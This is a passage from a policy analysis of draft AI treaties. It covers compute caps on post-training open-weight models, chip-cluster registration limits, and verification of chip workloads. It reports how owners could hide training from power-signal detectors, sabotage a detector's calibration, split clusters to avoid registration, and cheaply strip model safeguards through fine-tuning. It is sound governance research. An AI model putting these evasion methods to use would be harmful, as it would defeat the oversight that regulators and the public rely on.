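If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, then after one year a limit of 10^23 FLOP will allow training that would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP today, and after three years it will allow training that would take 2.7 × 10^24. After about two years, anybody could use the unrestricted 10^22 FLOP to do what takes 10^23 today, and could do it on 16 H100s in a week.

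Much of this could happen before the treaty begins. MIRI imagines an agreement taking effect one or two years after the draft, and adds that more recent data suggest a trend much faster than threefold. But the estimate is for first training runs, and progress in post-training may be less regular. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o in science and mathematics to a new post-training method, not to much more training computation. A cap set the year before would not have prevented that gain or given any warning of it.

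The treaty's technical body could lower the cap to keep up. Dividing it by three every year would bring it to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, well below the level the draft now leaves unrestricted. The body would then be banning runs that 16 H100s can finish in under three days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden clusters will be the first part of enforcement to fail. A reader of the forum copy of MIRI's post goes further, arguing that if 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100, were ever enough for superintelligence, nobody could enforce a limit, so a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

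Scher and colleagues restrict research to avoid this. But the limits on FLOP do almost nothing to enforce those restrictions, because people can test new methods with very little computing:

- For *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), researchers trained small models to summarize their own work on long problems. Each run took between 8 and 18 H100-hours, or less than 10^20 FLOP.
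- The runs in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took up to 288 hours of H200 time each, on one machine with four chips. That is about 10^21 FLOP at full speed.
- *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the cost of DeepScaleR, an earlier reasoning model, as 3,800 hours on older A100 chips, or about $4,500. Even at full speed this is roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

All of these are below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody has to report a run or keep to approved techniques. Somebody who found a much better method at this scale could apply it to K3 without inspectors seeing it, as long as the run stayed below the threshold. MIRI calls it a gamble that illicit research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence. The gamble is more likely to fail for existing weights, though with less at stake, because modestly improving a strong public model takes far less than building superintelligence.

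The cap is still worth having if research continues, but mainly for the first two or three years. Drafters should require a yearly review of the 10^23 limit, based on tests of what people can achieve within it. The technical body could run these tests by training the main public models up to the limit with the best methods then known.

### Capability and misuse

The cap can slow the growth of capability, but it can't prevent small-scale training that removes safeguards, which Casper and colleagues consider possible for any model. Governments should therefore not present it as a measure against criminals. It helps against them only indirectly, because a K3 without safeguards in 2030 would be less capable than it could have been with unlimited further training, and it doesn't hinder people who already find K3 good enough.

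*A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any change that increases capability. That wouldn't solve this either, since a model that has stopped refusing requests hasn't necessarily become more capable. Drafters could ban the publication of such derivatives, but that would be a rule about hosting and would have to be judged as one.

### Researchers and neglected languages

Casper and colleagues argue that being able to use and adapt open-weight models without central control is key to the models' benefits. A cap on further training is a form of central control, so researchers and people who adapt models to their own needs have reason to object to it.

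Most academic training runs are too small for the objection to apply. A group could repeat the DeepScaleR run without asking permission. The research restrictions threaten this work much more, since better methods for training general reasoning are close to what Article VIII is meant to stop. The article still allows application-specific research, for example in medical diagnosis or climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

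Language adaptation is a harder case, because teaching a model a language well can take a lot of text. Suppose a laboratory in Tokyo wants to train a 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens of Japanese. By the standard estimate, this takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the laboratory would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Training Qwen3-8B on the same text would take only 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and the laboratory wouldn't have to tell anyone. Training K3 on more than 160 billion tokens would be illegal.

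Speakers of a language with little digital text would rarely reach the limits, because 16 billion tokens may be more than anyone has collected in it. The limits would burden speakers of languages with plenty of text who want to use the largest models. Japan or Brazil might well accept an international check on this training but resent having two foreign governments carry it out.

The drafts address such complaints by allowing exceptions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires a two-thirds vote of its executive council instead. An exception can permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption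 that the body will approve a smaller run.

Neither version mentions language adaptation. Both also leave it unclear how the exceptions apply to older models, because they refer to the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but not to the 10^23 limit. If the technical body grants an exception for medical technology, a hospital that wants to train K3 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP could claim a presumption of approval, since the run falls between 10^22 and 10^24. The body could answer that the exceptions don't lift the ban on post-training above 10^23. A clause stating whether the exceptions apply to that ban would settle this.

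It would make sense to add languages to the list, on the condition that the training does not make the model much better at other tasks. A large collection of Japanese text also contains mathematics, program code and scientific papers, so training on it could improve far more than the model's Japanese. The laboratory could test the model before and after training on a fixed set of tasks in English, including hacking and AI research. If its scores rose by more than an agreed margin, the exception would lapse and the ordinary limit would apply to any further training.

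## Limiting use through control of chips

Using model weights requires hardware, so a treaty could regulate the hardware without restricting existing copies of Kimi K3. Very few companies can make the chips that run K3 quickly, although anyone can copy the weights in a day or two. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them.

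### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Article V of the MIRI draft covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (15,840 trillion 16-bit operations a second). Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so their owner doesn't have to declare them. An owner who adds a third server must declare all 24 chips and keep them in a facility open to inspectors. States must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

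Article V gives states 120 days to find, register and consolidate these clusters. An appendix has a different timetable, which starts with the largest:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | Deadline | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10 megawatts or more | Day 1 | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 megawatts | Day 10 | At the lower end, cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
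| 100 to 1,000 | 100 kilowatts to 1 megawatt | Day 100 | At the lower end, nothing distinctive |
| 16 to 100 | 16 to 100 kilowatts | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 or fewer | Up to 16 kilowatts | None | Nothing distinctive |

Under the article, an unregistered cluster of 40 H100s breaks the treaty after 120 days, but the appendix allows states two years to find it. The staged deadlines should be in the article, because otherwise states would be in breach over clusters that nobody expected them to have found.

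Even two years may not be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. If each of those were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

Other proposals set much higher limits. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence starting at 10^17 operations a second, and *Keep the Future Human* requires one starting at 10^18. These are roughly the combined speeds of 100 and 1,000 H100s, if the proposals count 16-bit operations.

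Registration alone doesn't limit the use of existing weights, because the MIRI draft lets registered clusters keep running old models. Limiting use would require a further rule on what registered clusters may run, and that rule still wouldn't cover anyone with too little hardware to have to register.

### Which models run below the limit

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the chips' memory with room to spare. The space they need is

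gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s, which leaves 609. Most of that remaining space holds current conversations, at about 70 kilobytes per token. If other overheads use 100 gigabytes, the cluster has room for about 70 conversations of 100,000 tokens each.

| Model | Weights | Gigabytes at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits |
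|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 120 | 60 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 671 | 336 | 252 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 | 377 | 282 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 | 1,400 | 1,050 |

All of these except K3 fit on 16 H100s at 8 bits per weight. K3's published files use slightly more than 4 bits per weight and are about 320 gigabytes too big, but a less accurate 3-bit copy would fit with 230 gigabytes to spare.

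However, the draft limits only computing speed, not memory. Sixteen H200s count the same as 16 H100s and have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, so they can run K3 as published. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, allows much more memory within the limit. It performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 107 of them stay just below 16 H100-equivalents. Together they have more than 10 terabytes of memory, enough for several copies of K3. They can also read that memory eight times as fast as 16 H100s can read theirs, and memory speed often limits how quickly a model generates text.

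By contrast, a standard server with eight B300s, the chips that Dell pairs with K3, counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have to register it. A rule that covers this server but not a room with 107 H20s is a poor way to limit inference. It makes more sense for training, where arithmetic speed matters more.

Even desktop computers can run K3. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory for about $9,500. Four of them could hold K3's files and, given the speed of their memory, generate at most about 14 tokens a second. That is slow for a business but faster than most people read. The four computers' combined computing speed is a small fraction of the limit.

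Drafters could add a second test based on a chip's memory or how fast the chip can read it, which would close the H20 gap. The US government used a similar test in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China. Setting the threshold low enough to catch every machine that can run a compressed K3 would be a mistake, because it would also cover ordinary database servers and small groups of desktops.

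### How much a small cluster can do

One loaded copy of a model can serve many conversations at once, so the number of tokens a cluster generates says more about its power than the number of copies it holds. At about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token, the output is

tokens per second ≈ u × cluster speed ÷ (2 × active weights)

Here u is the chips' actual speed as a share of their maximum speed. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that its service had generated 168 billion tokens in a day on an average of about 1,800 chips, which gives a u of about 8%. A small cluster usually has a lower u because it has fewer requests to process together, so 1% is a cautious lower figure.

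| Model on 16 H200s | Tokens a day | Simultaneous workers at 30 tokens a second each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 185 million to 1.5 billion | 70 to 570 |
| Kimi K3 | 66 to 530 million | 25 to 200 |

A person typing 40 words a minute for eight hours produces about 26,000 tokens, so even the lower figure for K3 equals the output of about 2,500 typists. This is far more than a private user needs, and enough for many hospitals or medium-sized companies.

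The output of one such cluster is still small by the standards of a large AI company. DeepSeek's service generated more than a hundred times as much as the cluster could at best. A state programme that wanted 10,000 K3 workers running day and night would need between about 800 and 6,300 H200s, well above the limit in the MIRI draft. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a limit of roughly 1,000 H100s, which would let a company run more than half of DeepSeek's 2025 service without a licence.

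An owner could also spread 160 chips over ten buildings. Separate copies of a finished model don't need fast links to each other, so the ten sites would produce nearly as much output as one large cluster. The MIRI draft forbids splitting up clusters to avoid registration. To enforce this, inspectors would have to find ten sites that each use about 16 kilowatts and show that they belong together.

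### Which harms need many chips

A model needs almost no computing power to help with a biological weapon. A person planning an attack might exchange a few hundred thousand tokens with it over several months, and four Mac Studios could generate that many in a day.

Hacking takes more computing power, but can still be done on a cluster below the limit. In research on how a larger token budget improves hacking, the model was given 10 million tokens per task. At that budget, 16 H200s could run K3 on between 6 and 50 tasks a day. A fraudster could use the same cluster to write at least 200,000 personal messages a day, at 300 tokens each. The supply of working email accounts would probably limit the fraud before computing power did.

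Mass surveillance does need scale. Suppose a government wants to run a model on every message in a country where 100 million people each send 50 a day, with 20 tokens per message. Processing those 100 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. Chips process input more efficiently than they generate output, so they might run at 30% of their maximum speed. At that rate, about 290 H100s would be enough, or about 60 with Qwen3-8B.

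Both clusters are above the limit, but a government that had joined the treaty could register them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check for banned training and research, and using an old model to read citizens' messages is neither. The cluster limit would therefore not stop this surveillance, which is one of the clearest examples of a harm that needs many chips.

The draft's chip rules fit automated AI research better than any other harm, since thousands of copies of a model working together could achieve much more than a few dozen. But AI research can also advance on small clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

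Controlling chips is a reasonable way to slow a large company or state that wants to use existing weights to build a stronger model, but it does very little against criminals.

### Checking what registered chips are doing

Inspectors at a registered cluster might want to know three things, each harder to check than the one before: whether the chips are training a model or only running one, which model it is, and what people are using it for.

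Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether a chip's power use can distinguish training from inference. They put a sensor around the power supply of a single H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of current, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

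They then tried to disguise the training. The most effective trick was to train an adapter in short bursts between stretches of ordinary inference. A detector trained on other tricks caught this 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule that looks for a brief dip in power raised that to at least 98%. The four tricks reduced training speed by 28–69%. The result matters for existing weights because adapters are the most common way to modify them.

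Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector only on permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. But the chips' owner could sabotage the detector by running some training while inspectors recorded the permitted work. A minute and a half of training in the recordings used to set the alarm level was enough to hide one kind of secret training completely.

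The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A rate estimated from one alarm is uncertain, though, and inspectors could ignore alarms that didn't appear on many chips at once, because a large training run uses many chips. Each experiment used only one chip, and Kimpson's used a model with only 168 million weights, so the results may not carry over to a cluster running K3.

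Inspectors could also make training difficult instead of trying to detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests connecting a group of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other but only slow links to the outside world. Text needs little bandwidth, so the group could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. This works less well for limiting further training of existing weights, because 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's cap on such training in about nine days on their own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that DeepMind has trained models over links with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

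Controlling which models chips run is harder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only approved chips can decrypt them. This could protect future models, but K3's unencrypted weights are already public. Chips could refuse to run models whose fingerprints are on a banned list, but the list would miss altered copies. Scher considers a list of approved models, with chips running nothing else, more promising. The closest precedent for that is copy protection for films and music, which has a poor record, and every harmless derivative of Qwen would need approval.

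To find out what people use a model for, inspectors would have to examine the text going in and out. Companies already scan this text with automatic filters for prohibited requests. Scher thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to what the filters detect, but would find it much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that all the text passes through the filters. Users can also disguise a request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the related problem of verifying a cluster's traffic when neither side trusts the other's equipment, but does not cover whether the declared work is allowed.

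Scher and colleagues say that it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor inference, and that monitoring might become impossible if AI keeps improving before a treaty takes effect.

Very little of this technology was ready in 2026. Governments could immediately send people to count chips and install cameras. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimated in 2025 that firmware requiring chips to renew a licence could be ready within a year, but that owners might tamper with it. Sealed modules that securely monitor a chip's work were several years away. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore depend mainly on inspectors in data centres, and under the MIRI draft many owners might have to switch off their chips.

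### Privacy, cost and small owners

Even a sensor on a power cable can threaten privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, so an inspector from a rival state might learn a company's secrets while checking that it isn't training a model. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements per second, so a treaty could allow only coarse recordings, which should reveal less.

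Reading users' text is far more invasive. A filter built to find banned AI research could be changed to look for political opponents, and Scher lists political repression and excessive surveillance among the risks. The proposed safeguard is to have software read the text and show a person only suspicious cases. This protects users from a curious inspector but not from a government that decides what counts as suspicious.

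Scher and colleagues answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by arguing that a race to superintelligence is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also propose narrow powers, shared control and openness about how governments use those powers. The argument about a race can justify checks on large training runs, but it is a weak reason to read what people ask an old model that nobody thinks is superintelligent. For existing weights, inspectors should check only for training unless a test shows that running a particular model at scale is dangerous.

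Small owners have a different complaint, because the draft's appendix would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents into shared, secure facilities. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider very onerous, since many companies already rent distant machines. But a hospital may run Qwen on its own premises so that patient records never leave the building. The hospital can probably stay below the limit, because 16 H200s can do the work of dozens of K3 assistants at once, while a university laboratory with 40 H100s would be above it.

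Moving chips, building secure facilities and employing inspectors would also be expensive, and the draft gives no total cost. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy small clusters or offer owners cheap electricity, and note that the US Constitution requires compensation if the government takes private property. States could reduce the cost by leaving clusters of 16 to 100 H100s on their owners' premises, with registration and occasional visits. That would make cheating easier, but inspectors would also have the most trouble finding these clusters if their owners hid them.

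The limit is meant to spare individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of smaller clusters and notice when someone assembles a larger one. Scher and colleagues warn that if training methods kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. The same objection already applies to controlling all use of K3, since it runs on four desktops.
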